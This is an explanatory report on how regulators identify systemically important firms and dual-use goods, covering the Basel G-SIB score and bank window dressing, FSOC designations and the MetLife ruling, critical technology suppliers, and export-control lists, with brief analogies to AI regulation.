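Regulators use a score that combines several measures to identify the banks whose failure would do the most damage worldwide. The Basel Committee, an international group of central banks and bank supervisors, designed the score after the financial crisis. The score is not meant to predict which banks will fail.

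Size alone is a poor guide to that damage. A bank with a modest balance sheet may process payments or hold securities for thousands of other institutions, which could not quickly replace it. The committee therefore uses five categories, each worth a fifth of the score:

- **Size**, which includes some commitments that do not appear on the balance sheet.
- **Interconnectedness**, meaning what the bank owes to and is owed by other financial firms, and the securities it has issued.
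- **Substitutability**, meaning how hard it would be to replace the bank in services such as payments.
- **Complexity**, which includes derivatives and assets that are hard to value.
- **Cross-border activity.**

In each category, the committee calculates the bank's share of the total for a worldwide sample of large banks. If a category has several indicators, the committee takes their weighted average. It then averages the five category shares and expresses the result in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point.

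Suppose a bank has 3 percent of the world total for size, 2 percent for interconnectedness, 2.5 percent for substitutability, 2.3 percent for complexity and 2 percent for cross-border activity. The average is 2.36 percent, so the bank scores 236. Any bank scoring 130 or more is a global systemically important bank, or G-SIB, and must hold extra capital. The amount depends on which "bucket" its score falls into. National supervisors can also use their judgement to add a bank that scores below 130.

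| Score | Extra capital, as a share of risk-weighted assets |
|---|---|
| 130–229 | 1.0% |
| 230–329 | 1.5% |
| 330–429 | 2.0% |
| 430–529 | 2.5% |
| 530–629 | 3.5% |

Risk-weighted assets are a bank's assets adjusted for how likely they are to lose value, so that a risky loan counts for more than cash. If the bank with 236 points has $500 billion of them, its surcharge of 1.5 percent comes to $7.5 billion. If it cut its score by seven points to 229, it would move into the lower bucket, where the surcharge is 1 percent, or $5 billion. It would then need $2.5 billion less capital, which it could pay out to shareholders or use to support more lending.

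A bank's surcharge depends on figures from a single date, the end of its financial year, and takes effect about two years later. A bank that shrinks for a few days in December can therefore lower its surcharge for a whole year.

Shedding seven points can be fairly easy. To do it entirely through complexity, the bank would have to cut its share in that category from 2.3 to 1.95 percent. One of the category's three equally weighted indicators is the notional amount of privately traded derivatives, the sum used to calculate payments on the contracts. If the bank changed only this indicator, its share of it would have to fall by 1.05 percentage points. With a sample total of $600 trillion, that would mean removing $6.3 trillion of contracts. But the notional amount doesn't measure money at risk. Two contracts that offset each other both count toward the total, and a bank can often cancel both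 while hardly changing its exposure. Doing so would cut the surcharge by a third while leaving the damage from the bank's failure nearly the same.

### Window dressing at year-end

Accountants call a temporary change made for a reporting date "window dressing". Some activity would decline in late December even without the score, because clients trade less and some countries base bank taxes on year-end balance sheets. To link a decline to the score, researchers have to show that it is larger at banks with more to gain from a lower score.

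In *Behind the Scenes of the Beauty Contest* (2019), Behn and co-authors at the European Central Bank found evidence of such behaviour among European banks. In *Is Window Dressing by Banks Systemically Important?* (2021), Garcia, Lewrick and Sečnik at the Bank for International Settlements reached a similar conclusion, and found that the behaviour could lower a bank's surcharge or keep the bank off the G-SIB list. In *How Do U.S. Global Systemically Important Banks Lower Their Capital Surcharges?* (2020), Federal Reserve staff found that American banks did so mainly by cutting the notional amount of their derivatives in the fourth quarter, which is consistent with the arithmetic above.

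Because the score measures shares, one bank's window dressing affects the others. If every bank in the sample cut its activity by 5 percent on the same day, their shares would not change. If only some did, their scores would fall and the other banks' scores would rise. A bank that would rather not manipulate its figures may therefore do so to avoid a higher surcharge.

The behaviour can also disrupt markets. Large banks lend cash overnight against securities, and investment funds and smaller banks depend on these loans. When several large banks cut this lending for the same reporting date, borrowers may have to pay much more for cash at a time of year when it is already scarce.

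### Averaging and smaller steps

In March 2024 the Basel Committee proposed basing the score on averages over the year instead of year-end figures. How much this helps depends on how often banks take the measurements.

If scores were averaged daily, the bank that scores 236 for most of the year and 229 in the last week of December would average almost 236 and stay in the higher bucket. An average of four quarter-ends would also keep it there, at 234.25. But a bank that normally scores 231 and sheds seven points only in December would average 229.25 and move to the lower bucket. Even the first bank could get there by shrinking at the end of every quarter, which would spread the disruption over four dates a year. Under daily averaging, a bank that wants a lower bucket has little choice but to reduce its activity for much of the year, which is what the surcharge is meant to encourage. Daily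 data cost more to collect, especially for indicators that banks do not otherwise calculate every day. For AI, averaging would suit measures such as user numbers better than training compute, which only accumulates.

The Fed's proposal of March 2026 would average certain indicators to limit year-end window dressing and would use narrower score bands, according to Forvis Mazars' *An Overview of the Modernization of the US Regulatory Capital Framework*. Narrower bands create more boundaries but reduce the reward for dropping below one. Suppose the surcharge rose by 0.1 percentage points for every 20 points of score instead of 0.5 for every 100. Our bank could then save only $500 million by dropping one band. If the surcharge rose smoothly with the score, lowering its score by seven points would save it $175 million.

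A capital surcharge can rise in small steps because regulators can require any amount of capital. A duty to publish a safety framework is harder to grade this way, although a law can impose several duties, each starting at a different level.

### Keeping the measure current

The Basel score adjusts for growth. If every bank in the sample doubles in size, the total also doubles and no score changes. The American version adjusts only partly. The Fed calculates each G-SIB's surcharge by two methods and applies the higher result. Method 1 follows Basel. Method 2 replaces substitutability with short-term wholesale funding, and multiplies most of a bank's figures by fixed coefficients instead of dividing them by a current world total. A bank's Method 2 score therefore rises as the economy grows, even if its share of world banking stays the same.

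The largest American banks have complained about this for years. *The 2026 GSIB Surcharge Proposal*, by Campbell, Flowers and colleagues, argues that economic growth has raised surcharges without any increase in systemic importance. A group that lobbies for the banks published the paper, and the banks have an obvious interest in its conclusion, but the effect is real and the Federal Reserve accepts it. The Fed's proposal would adjust the coefficients once for past changes and then every year for economic growth and inflation.

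Indexing to the economy is not equivalent to the Basel method. The two differ when the banking system as a whole outgrows the economy:

| Measure | All banks and the economy double | All banks double, the economy does not grow |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed coefficients | Scores double | Scores double |
| Share of the world total | Scores stay the same | Scores stay the same |
| Coefficients indexed to the economy | Scores stay the same | Scores double |

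A purely relative score cannot register a danger that grows everywhere at once. The EU's relative definition of "high-impact capabilities" has the same limitation.

The choice of index also affects how many banks a threshold covers. The coefficients would follow a three-year average of nominal gross domestic product (GDP), while the Fed's other capital proposals would adjust their thresholds only for consumer prices, according to a statement from the Federal Reserve (2026). If prices and real output each grew by 2 percent a year, a threshold tied to nominal GDP would rise by about 48 percent in ten years, while one tied to prices would rise by 22 percent and gradually cover more banks.

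Even the banks that want lower surcharges disagree about the formula. Method 2 currently divides a bank's short-term wholesale funding by its risk-weighted assets, which favours banks with many such assets. In its published notice, the Fed proposes to remove the division and set the weight of funding at about 20 percent of total scores. *Clash of titans* (Volkova, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley supported removing the division, while JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America raised concerns. A score with several components is harder to game than a single number, but it gives firms more details to lobby over.

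Walker (2026), in *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record*, reported that by December 2026 six American banks had higher surcharges under the domestic rules than under Basel's, and that the gap was the widest on record. Bowman testified in November that she expected the Fed to finalise the new surcharge rule shortly, but she gave no date. The Basel framework may also change. Raising the reporting threshold to €350 billion could spare 24 banks from submitting data, according to Walker (2026) in *Basel G-Sib rule change could spare 24 banks reporting*.

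*Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision* (Berry, 2026) reported in October that the Fed also plans to let banks hold more assets before tougher standards apply. A proposal still in preparation would adjust the fixed dollar amounts in the Fed's own regulations every five years for inflation and economic growth. Some of these amounts have stayed the same for four decades, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*, and Bowman argues that they burden banks whose relative size and risk have not changed. The Fed cannot index the $250 billion line in this way because Congress wrote it into the statute.

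## What happened when financial firms were designated case by case?

The Dodd-Frank Act relies on designation instead of a size threshold for insurers, finance companies and other "nonbank financial companies". Under section 113, the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of regulators, decides which companies to designate, and the Fed then supervises them. The Council designated four companies in 2013 and 2014. By the end of 2018 all four had lost the designation, one because it had sold most of its business and another because it had won in court.

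The Council has ten voting members: the Treasury Secretary, the heads of eight other federal agencies and an insurance expert. Two-thirds of the members then serving, including the Treasury Secretary, must vote for a designation.

### The criteria and the screen

A company is eligible if financial activities account for at least 85 percent of its revenue or of its assets. The Council can designate an eligible company if it finds that the company's "material financial distress" could threaten the country's financial stability, or that the nature, size, connections or mix of the company's activities could do so even if the company is healthy.

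Congress listed ten factors for the Council to consider, including the company's borrowing, its dealings with other large financial firms, its importance as a source of credit, its reliance on short-term funding and how closely other agencies already regulate it. The Council may add "any other risk-related factors" it considers appropriate. Unlike the Basel score for banks, the list has no weights or cutoff.

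In its 2012 guidance, the Council sorted the factors into six categories. Size, interconnectedness and substitutability show how much a company's distress could harm others. Leverage (how heavily the company relies on borrowed money), liquidity risk and existing regulation show how vulnerable the company is to distress. The Council later lost a lawsuit partly because of this distinction.

The guidance also set out a review in three stages. Stage 1 was a numerical screen, which picked out companies that had at least $50 billion in assets and met any one of these conditions:

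- $30 billion in credit default swaps, which pay out if the company defaults on its debt
- $3.5 billion in derivative liabilities
- $20 billion in outstanding debt
- assets at least 15 times equity
- debt due within a year equal to at least 10 percent of assets

Suppose an insurer has $80 billion in assets, $8 billion in equity, $15 billion in debt and few derivatives. If $9 billion of the debt falls due within a year, its short-term debt is about 11 percent of assets and the screen catches it. The insurer could bring the ratio below 9 percent and escape the screen by refinancing $2 billion of that debt over 13 months. It would gain little by doing so, because the Council used the screen only to decide which companies to look at first and had reserved the right to review companies that the screen missed.

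In Stage 2 the Council studied the selected companies, mostly using public information and other regulators' records. Companies learned they were under review only when they reached Stage 3, where they could submit evidence and ask for a hearing. The Council then voted on a proposed designation and, after any hearing, voted again on a final one.

### AIG, GE Capital and Prudential

The Council designated the insurer AIG and the finance company GE Capital in July 2013. AIG was the obvious candidate because in 2008 it had faced ruinous claims on contracts that insured mortgage securities, and the government had committed up to $182 billion to rescue it. Donald Kohn, then the Fed's vice chairman, told senators in 2009 that AIG had failed to protect itself against "a very unlikely event", a massive weakening in housing and the economy. The Council released AIG in September 2017 by six votes to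 three, after the company cut its debt, its derivatives and its total assets.

GE Capital, the lending arm of General Electric, had financed long-term loans partly with short-term debt, and needed government support when investors stopped renewing that debt in 2008. In April 2015 General Electric announced that it would sell most of GE Capital and then ask the Council to lift the designation. The Council lifted it in June 2016. By then GE Capital had shed more than half its assets, relied much less on short-term debt and no longer lent to American consumers or small businesses.

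Judging by what happened to the risk, GE Capital's exit looks more like the rule working as intended than like evasion. Wells Fargo, already on the list of global systemically important banks, bought much of the commercial lending business, and the credit card business became a separate company, Synchrony, under Fed supervision. Some property assets went to Blackstone, an investment firm the Fed did not supervise. But the Council had mainly worried that a single large company could run out of short-term funding and bring down its lenders, and that company had largely ceased to exist.

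General Electric might have sold much of GE Capital even without the designation, since its chief executive also argued that large finance companies funded by the markets could no longer earn acceptable returns. But the lack of a numerical exit threshold did matter. A bank can stop growing at $49 billion in assets, whereas GE Capital had to persuade the Council that it no longer posed a threat. The Council must review every designation each year.

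A company can also leave the list without shrinking, if the regulators reassess it. The Council designated Prudential, an insurer, in September 2013 over the company's objections and released it in October 2018, although its assets had grown. The Council relied largely on new analysis and concluded that even a forced sale of Prudential's assets would probably not disrupt important markets. Most of the Council's members had changed since 2013.

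### The MetLife ruling

MetLife, then the country's largest publicly traded insurer, had more than $900 billion in assets. Until 2013 it owned a bank, which put the whole group under stricter Fed supervision. That supervision ended when MetLife sold the bank, though its insurance business had not changed. The Council reviewed the company for 17 months, during which MetLife submitted more than 21,000 pages. In December 2014 the Council voted nine to one to designate it and issued a 341-page decision.

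The Council mainly feared that many customers and trading partners would demand their money back from MetLife at once. Some of MetLife's products let them do so at short notice, and the company typically owed about $30 billion through its securities-lending programme. If MetLife had to sell assets quickly to pay everyone, prices could fall and hurt other firms that held similar assets. According to Insurance Journal's *Judge Calls FSOC Review of MetLife ‘Fatally Flawed;’ Government Vows Appeal* (2016), MetLife's chief executive, Steven Kandarian, countered that state regulators supervised the company well and that it was not exposed to sudden withdrawals the way banks are.

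MetLife sued, arguing first that it was not eligible for designation because its foreign insurance business did not count as "financial" under the act. More than 30 percent of its assets and 25 percent of its revenue were foreign, so excluding them would put MetLife below the 85 percent threshold on both tests. Judge Rosemary Collyer (2016), in *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*, rejected this argument, partly because the foreign assets were at least related to MetLife's financial activities at home. The Council had also pointed out that when MetLife sought financial holding company status in 2000, it certified that the vast majority of its subsidiaries were financial.

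Collyer nevertheless cancelled the designation in March 2016. She found that the Council had departed from its own guidance while insisting that it had changed nothing. Under the guidance, the Council was supposed to use three of the six categories to assess a company's vulnerability to distress. In MetLife's case it had used all six to assess the effects of distress and had assumed that distress would occur. Collyer wrote that an agency may change its policy, but it has to acknowledge the change and give good reasons.

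She also found that the Council had not shown how MetLife's distress would cause severe damage. It had added up what other firms stood to lose without subtracting collateral, the assets that MetLife had pledged to cover its debts. The Council answered that lenders who seized the collateral would sell it, which would push down prices and hurt others. That worry is reasonable, but the Council had not estimated the lenders' losses or the fall in prices. Collyer observed that this reasoning would have suited a designation based on size and connections alone, but the Council had relied only on the risk from MetLife's distress. The one voting member who dissented had also suggested considering size and connections as a ground.

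Collyer's last objection was that the Council had refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife. The Council had refused because Congress did not list cost among the ten factors. Collyer relied on *Michigan v. EPA*, a 2015 Supreme Court decision that required the EPA to consider costs before deciding that a regulation was "appropriate". Dodd-Frank also uses that word, but only for "risk-related" factors. She concluded that cost was related to risk because billions of dollars in new costs could make MetLife more likely to fail.

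### Objections to the ruling

The government appealed. Its lawyers argued in *Brief for Appellant* (Mizer, Phillips and colleagues, 2016) that the statute requires the Council to assume a company is in distress and judge what could follow. They said Congress wrote it this way because the failures of 2008 had surprised almost everyone. A regulator who had assessed AIG's chance of failure in 2006 would probably have found it tiny. The lawyers also denied that the guidance promised an assessment of a company's chance of failure. High leverage makes a company more vulnerable, but it also increases the damage to others if the company fails, so the Council could study a company's leverage without estimating how likely it was to fail.

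They argued that Congress had already decided that supervision was worth its cost for any company whose distress could threaten the financial system, and that the Council should not reopen the question. Treasury Secretary Jack Lew complained that the ruling left MetLife with "even less oversight than before the financial crisis", Insurance Journal reported.

The appeals court never ruled, because the Trump administration dropped the appeal in January 2018. Collyer's opinion remains the only ruling on these questions, and as a trial court's decision it does not bind other judges.

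The argument about the guidance is more convincing than the one about cost. A company deciding how to respond to a review needs to know what the regulator will examine, and the Council could have solved the problem by openly changing its guidance. As for cost, much of the expense of supervision comes from holding more capital, which may reduce shareholders' returns but leaves the company better able to absorb losses. But the Fed had not yet written its standards for designated insurers, so MetLife could not know what requirements it would face. Under the EU AI Act, by contrast, the duties are already in the law when the Commission designates a model.

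Weighing costs and benefits also requires estimating the probability of a company's distress, which the government thought nobody could do. Suppose a company's distress would do $500 billion of damage, and designation would halve the yearly chance of distress at a cost of $300 million a year. If the chance fell from 1 in 500 to 1 in 1,000, designation would prevent $500 million of expected damage a year and would be worthwhile. If it fell from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 10,000, designation would prevent only $50 million a year and would not be worthwhile. A few decades of financial history are far too short to show which case applies.

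### Regulating firms or regulating activities

Since the MetLife case, the Council has changed its guidance twice and proposed to change it again. The main dispute is whether regulators should begin with dangerous companies or with dangerous activities, such as a type of loan or investment product. The latest proposal, *Authority To Require Supervision and Regulation of Certain Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), compares the Council's recent positions.

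| | 2012 guidance | 2019 guidance | 2023 guidance | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activities before firms | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Costs weighed against benefits | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Likelihood of distress assessed | Disputed in court | Yes | No | Yes |
| Meaning of a "threat" to stability | Significant damage to the economy | Severe damage to the economy | Substantial impairment of the financial system's support for the economy | Severe damage to the economy |

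Under the activities-based approach, the Council looks across markets for products and practices that could cause problems. It then works with the agencies that already regulate those products and practices, and considers designating a company only if the agencies cannot or do not deal with the problems.

Supporters of this approach point out that designating one company leaves its rivals free to do the same thing. If five insurers sell a product that customers can cash in overnight, and the Council designates only the largest, customers may move to the other four and take the risk with them. A rule about the product would cover all five and give none of them an advantage. The agencies closest to a market also usually know more about it than the Council does. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants the Council to focus first on risks from specific activities, according to the Treasury Department.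 The Investment Company Institute, the fund industry's trade association, called the proposal "much needed" in *FSOC Moves Toward More Tailored Systemic Risk Framework* (2026), but its members include companies that the Council might otherwise designate.

The case for designating companies starts with AIG. Its insurance subsidiaries had their own regulators, but, as Kohn told the Senate, "no one was minding the whole company". An activity that looks safe on its own can become dangerous when a company combines it with others and funds them all from the same pool of cash. The Council can only recommend tighter rules for activities. Agencies do not have to follow its recommendations, and some activities have no federal regulator. Designation, by contrast, gives the Fed binding authority over the company. When the Council dropped the activities-first approach in 2023, it said it wanted to respond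 to threats wherever they came from. Janet Yellen, then the Treasury Secretary, warned that designating a company under the 2019 procedure could take six years.

Neither side has much evidence. No nonbank has gone through a financial crisis while designated, and the Council has designated none since MetLife, even after it made designation easier in 2023. Its activities-based work has also produced few measurable results. In 2020 the Council reviewed the secondary mortgage market, where investors buy home loans from lenders. It encouraged the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two largest buyers, to require them to hold enough capital.

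The disagreement is therefore about how far to trust the existing agencies. If they have both the authority and the will to act, rules about activities cover more of the market and distort competition less. Otherwise, the activities-first approach mainly delays the Council's use of its only binding tool.

### The 2026 proposal

The Council voted unanimously in March 2026 to publish its proposal for comment. The proposal largely returns to the 2019 approach, with some changes. If the Council identified a risk, it could send the responsible agency a written notice and ask for a written plan with a timetable. Before designating a company, it would identify steps that the company or its regulators could take to remove the threat. A company in GE Capital's position could then learn what to change before it was designated, instead of working out afterwards how to be released from designation.

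The proposal also addresses part of the dispute over likelihood. The Council would estimate a company's chance of distress assuming that the economy was already weak and the financial industry under stress. It would not have to find that distress was reasonably likely, because it concedes that failures are hard to predict. The Council would use the estimate when comparing costs and benefits, although tiny probabilities can reverse the result of that comparison.

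Public Citizen, a consumer group, and two allied organisations object in their *Comment to FSOC* that the proposal would make it harder to designate dangerous firms. The law firm Debevoise raises no such objection in *Back to the Future* (2026), but it also expects the path to designation to become longer and narrower. Sullivan & Cromwell, another law firm, notes that the Council would for the first time consider obstacles to economic growth when looking for risks to stability. Regulation itself could then count as a source of financial instability.

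The proposal was not yet final in autumn 2026. The comment period closed in May, and the Council was still working on the final text in July, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *READOUT* (2026) of that month's meeting. *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026) reports that on September 29 the Council voted on its budget and the minutes of its previous meeting, but lists no vote on the guidance. The 2023 guidance stays in force until the Council adopts a replacement.

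The repeated reversals show that companies can't rely much on guidance that each new administration can rewrite. The FSOC Improvement Act, a bill before Congress that the Investment Company Institute supports, would require the Council to consider alternatives before designating a company, and a later Council could not undo that requirement on its own.

### The global list of insurers

International regulators also stopped designating insurers. In 2013 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among major economies, published a list of nine global systemically important insurers, including AIG, MetLife and Prudential. The International Association of Insurance Supervisors had designed the method, which resembled the one for banks. The Board suspended the list at the start of 2020 and discontinued it in December 2022.

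The insurance supervisors had concluded that a list divided companies too sharply, because it placed extra requirements on a handful of insurers and none on others that might run the same risks. Under the framework that replaced the list, supervisors watch for dangerous activities across the whole industry and can apply stronger measures wherever they find a problem. They still monitor individual companies, collecting detailed data from about 60 large insurers.

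### Designation by role

Regulators have had less trouble designating companies that provide a service others cannot do without. Title VIII of Dodd-Frank lets the Council designate payment systems, clearing houses and similar "financial market utilities". A clearing house stands between buyers and sellers and completes their trades if one side fails to pay. If a major clearing house stopped working, thousands of firms would not know whether they would be paid.

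The Council designated eight utilities in July 2012, and all eight were still designated when it released Prudential, the last of the four nonbanks, in 2018. This is probably partly because a utility's main business is the service that others depend on, so it can't easily dispute its importance or sell off the business that makes it important. Designation also has advantages for a utility, since the Fed can give it an account and lend to it in an emergency. MetLife saw mostly disadvantages in its own designation, so it had more reason to fight.

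The European Union applies similar reasoning to technology suppliers. Banks increasingly run their systems on computers owned by a few cloud companies, so one supplier's failure could disrupt many banks at once. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which took effect in January 2025, the EU's three financial supervisory authorities can designate a supplier as critical. They designated the first 19 in November 2025, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The authorities can inspect these companies, make recommendations and fine them for failing to cooperate.

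The United Kingdom has a similar regime for "critical third parties". The Treasury designates them, usually on the advice of the financial regulators. It can designate a supplier only if a failure of the supplier's services could threaten the stability of the British financial system or confidence in it. The regulators' rules took effect in January 2025, but they bind a supplier only once the Treasury has designated it.

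The three regimes use overlapping criteria to decide whether others depend on a company:

| Criterion | American utilities | EU technology suppliers | UK technology suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Value of transactions processed | Number of financial firms served and their total assets | Number and type of financial firms served |
| Importance of the service | Effect of a failure on markets and institutions | Use in critical or important functions | Use in essential services |
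| Connections | Exposures to trading partners and links with other utilities | Reliance by systemically important firms, including through subcontractors | Links that could spread a disruption |
| Ease of replacement | Part of judging the effect of a failure | Available alternatives and the difficulty of moving data | Considered by regulators when advising the Treasury |

No single criterion is enough to identify a critical supplier. A company that supplies every bank with office stationery has many customers, but they could all keep making payments if it closed. A specialised supplier with only six customers could be critical if those six were the largest banks and needed a year to replace it. Subcontractors also need to be counted, because otherwise a cloud company could sell through intermediaries and appear to have few financial customers.

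These criteria do not depend on how a supplier built its technology. If enough banks came to rely on one general-purpose AI model for critical work, European or British authorities could consider designating its developer, regardless of how much compute was used to train the model. They would need to know who used the model and for what. DORA helps by requiring financial firms to keep registers of their contracts with technology suppliers and to record which contracts support critical functions. The closest equivalent in the EU AI Act is the number of registered business users in Annex XIII, which does not show what those businesses use the model for or how quickly they could switch to another.

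## How do export-control lists decide what counts as dual-use?

Export controls mostly describe products, and foreign armies buy many of the same products as everyone else. Diffie and Landau point out in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (2005) that armies need vehicles, clothing and copying machines, so a government that blocked every sale useful to an unfriendly army would have little trade left. Governments therefore publish lists of the dual-use goods, software and technologies that concern them most, and exporters need a licence to send listed items to certain countries.

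### Who writes the list

Many governments start from a list drawn up by the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that includes the United States, Russia, India and most of the EU, but not China. It succeeded COCOM, through which the United States and its allies coordinated export controls during the Cold War. The group works by consensus, so any member can block a proposal, according to the Arms Control Association.

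Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement approve changes to its control list at a meeting each December. In 2025 they revised the entries for lasers and imaging sensors, among others, and removed some temperature sensors and underwater lights that no longer had military significance, according to the *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). Members can also remove an item that still has military uses. They dropped a group of silicone fluids because countries outside the arrangement had become able to make or obtain them, the US Commerce Department explained when it updated its own list.

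Wassenaar decisions have no legal force in a member country until that country puts them into its own law. The United States does this through the Commerce Control List, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security maintains. The EU uses Annex I of its dual-use regulation, which combines the Wassenaar list with lists from similar groups for nuclear, missile, chemical and biological items.

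The State Department controls American weapons through a separate Munitions List, which has much stricter rules. Exporters need approval for each product and customer. Diffie and Landau add that officials may refuse a munitions licence even if the buyer can easily get the same thing elsewhere, whereas dual-use controls take foreign supply into account. Two of the disputes described below were largely about which list an item belonged on.

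### Reading an entry

Each entry has a code. In 4D004, the 4 stands for computers and the D for software. Other letters stand for equipment (A), test and production equipment (B), materials (C) and technology (E), which here means technical know-how. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) proposed 4D004 to control the tools behind spyware:

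| Part of the entry | Content | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Software "specially designed" or modified to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with "intrusion software" | Covers the tools that build and direct spyware |
| Definition | Intrusion software evades monitoring tools or defeats protective measures, and also either extracts or changes data or makes a program run outside instructions | Requires both concealment or circumvention and a harmful action |
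| Exclusions | Debuggers, reverse-engineering tools, copyright-protection software and programs for tracking a firm's own devices | Spares common products that work in similar ways |
| Reasons for control | National security, regional stability, anti-terrorism | Determine, with a chart of countries, where exporters need a licence: here, everywhere except Canada |
| Licence exceptions | Almost none, apart from exports for the US government | Leave exporters few ways to avoid applying |

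A program that hides from a phone's antivirus software and copies the owner's messages is intrusion software. A backup program may copy the same messages, but it falls outside the definition because it does not hide. The control-list entry covers the software that builds and controls the spyware, not the spyware itself, since otherwise a traveller with an infected phone could become an exporter.

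Many entries also set numerical limits on, for example, encryption key length or computer performance. This entry has none because its technical conditions all concern what the software does.

### "Specially designed"

The words "specially designed" keep ordinary programming tools out of 4D004, even though spyware developers also use those tools. The phrase appears throughout both American lists, and exporters long argued about its meaning. In *"Specially Designed" Definition* (2012), the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a single definition for both, which took effect in October 2013.

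The test first catches items broadly and then releases some of them. It catches an item if its development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for the performance or function the entry describes. It also catches any part, accessory or software for use in or with a listed product.

Suppose a company makes a lens mount for a thermal camera whose specially designed parts are on the list. The test catches the mount because it is for use in a listed camera. The company can still sell it as an unlisted part in any of these cases:

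- The part is simple hardware. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *"Specially Designed" Decision Tool* gives screws, washers and springs as examples.
- An equivalent mount is already in use in an unlisted camera that has gone into production.
- The company developed the mount for both listed and unlisted cameras.
- The company developed it as a general-purpose part, with no particular type of product in mind.

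To use either of the last two releases, the company needs documents from the time of development. It cannot qualify by avoiding questions about its customers. Under the parallel definition for weapons, reproduced in FindLaw's *Specially designed*, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, and that awareness is inferred when someone deliberately avoids the facts.

The releases apply to parts, accessories and software, but not to complete products. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Specially Designed FAQs*, the "peculiarly responsible" condition determines whether a finished machine is specially designed. The releases also do not apply when "specially designed" appears in an exclusion. If an entry excludes parts specially designed for medical scanners, applying the releases would mean that an ordinary screw for a scanner no longer counted as specially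 designed and so was no longer excluded.

The test makes a product's legal status depend partly on its history. Two identical mounts can be classified differently because one company planned for civilian customers and kept the paperwork. Companies therefore can't escape the list through cosmetic redesign, but they benefit from planning a civilian version from the start, even if they expect to sell few.

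### Catch-all clauses

No list can describe everything that a weapons programme might use, so a catch-all clause requires a licence for an unlisted item if the exporter knows, or has been told by the government, that the item is for a dangerous end use or end user. In American regulations, "EAR99" means an item that is covered but not listed. A company can usually export an EAR99 pump without a licence, but it needs one if the pump is for a missile programme.

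The EU regulation has similar clauses for weapons of mass destruction and for military uses in countries under an arms embargo. A clause added in 2021 covers unlisted surveillance tools that may be intended for internal repression or serious human rights violations.

Rules about intent can also stop an exporter from splitting a listed system into unlisted pieces. The 2015 proposal's entry for internet surveillance systems covered only products with every listed function. The bureau pointed out that its regulations also prohibit exporting equipment with fewer functions if the exporter intends it to be combined with other equipment into such a system.

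Catch-all clauses work best when sellers can identify their customers. A factory can ask who is buying its pumps, but a programmer who posts code online cannot know who will download it. The American encryption rules of January 2000 therefore provided that posting open-source code on the internet would not by itself establish knowledge of a prohibited export. A company that publishes an AI model for anyone to download would also have difficulty identifying its users.

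### A temporary entry for AI software

New technology may warrant control before Wassenaar members have agreed on an entry for it. In 2012 the Bureau of Industry and Security created a holding category, the 0Y521 series, for such items. The Commerce Department can add an item, with the agreement of the Defense and State Departments, if the item may give the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage or if foreign policy justifies control. The classification lasts one year, after which the item becomes EAR99 unless officials have extended the classification or moved the item to a permanent entry.

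In January 2020 the bureau used this category for software that trains a deep convolutional neural network, a type of AI model common in image recognition, to analyse satellite and similar images. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020), the control applied only to software that did all of the following:

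1. gave users a graphical interface for picking out examples of an object, such as a vehicle or a house
2. reduced differences in scale, colour and rotation among those examples
3. trained the network to detect the object
4. used the trained network to find the object in images by matching its rotational pattern

This wording left most image-recognition software uncontrolled, but it was easy to avoid. A developer could replace the graphical interface with typed commands without reducing the software's analytical power. The entry also named one type of neural network, and developers have since built many image models on transformers, a different type.

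The bureau could extend the control for two more years only if the United States had proposed an international version. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022) explains that American officials sent a proposal to Wassenaar within the first year, but that the pandemic prevented a formal meeting in 2020 and limited discussion in 2021. The second extension ran until January 6, 2023. Two years later, the table in the bureau's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774* still showed that date and no later extension, so the software had apparently become EAR99. An expiry date is meant to make officials reconsider a hasty control, but here it made the control depend on a negotiation that barely took place. The published notices don't suggest that anyone had found the software harmless.

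### Encryption

For most of the Cold War, encryption was almost entirely a military technology, and American law treated it as a munition. Companies began to need it in the 1970s and 1980s as their computers exchanged more data. Officials tried to separate civilian from military encryption by strength, measured by the length of the key in bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try.

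In 1992 the National Security Agency, the Commerce Department and the software company RSA Data Security agreed on easier approval for certain products with keys of up to 40 bits. Diffie and Landau estimate that a personal computer could then break such a key in about a month. Breaking a 56-bit key on the same machine would have taken about 65,000 (2^16) times as long, or more than 5,000 years.

The 40-bit limit on encryption suited neither businesses nor intelligence agencies. It provided a month of secrecy, which was too short for business plans or personnel files. But the agencies had only a fraction of a second to decide whether to record a message, so even weak encryption would have obstructed them if it became common. Changing the limit in either direction would have helped one side and hurt the other.

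Officials moved most encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce list in 1996 and raised the general limit on exported keys to 56 bits in 1998. That December the Wassenaar members agreed to stop controlling mass-market products with keys of up to 64 bits. By then many customers wanted 128-bit keys. The limits also weakened security inside the United States, because companies found it expensive to make a strong version for Americans and a weak one for everyone else.

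In January 2000, the US government stopped relying on key length to control encryption exports. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) let companies export encryption of any strength to non-government customers in most countries after a technical review. Companies could also export "retail" products to government customers, but other sales to governments still required a licence. Officials decided what counted as retail by looking at how widely a product was sold, whether the seller adapted it for each buyer and how much support it needed. In December 2000, according to Koops in *Crypto Law Survey*, Wassenaar members also lifted the 64-bit limit for mass-market products.

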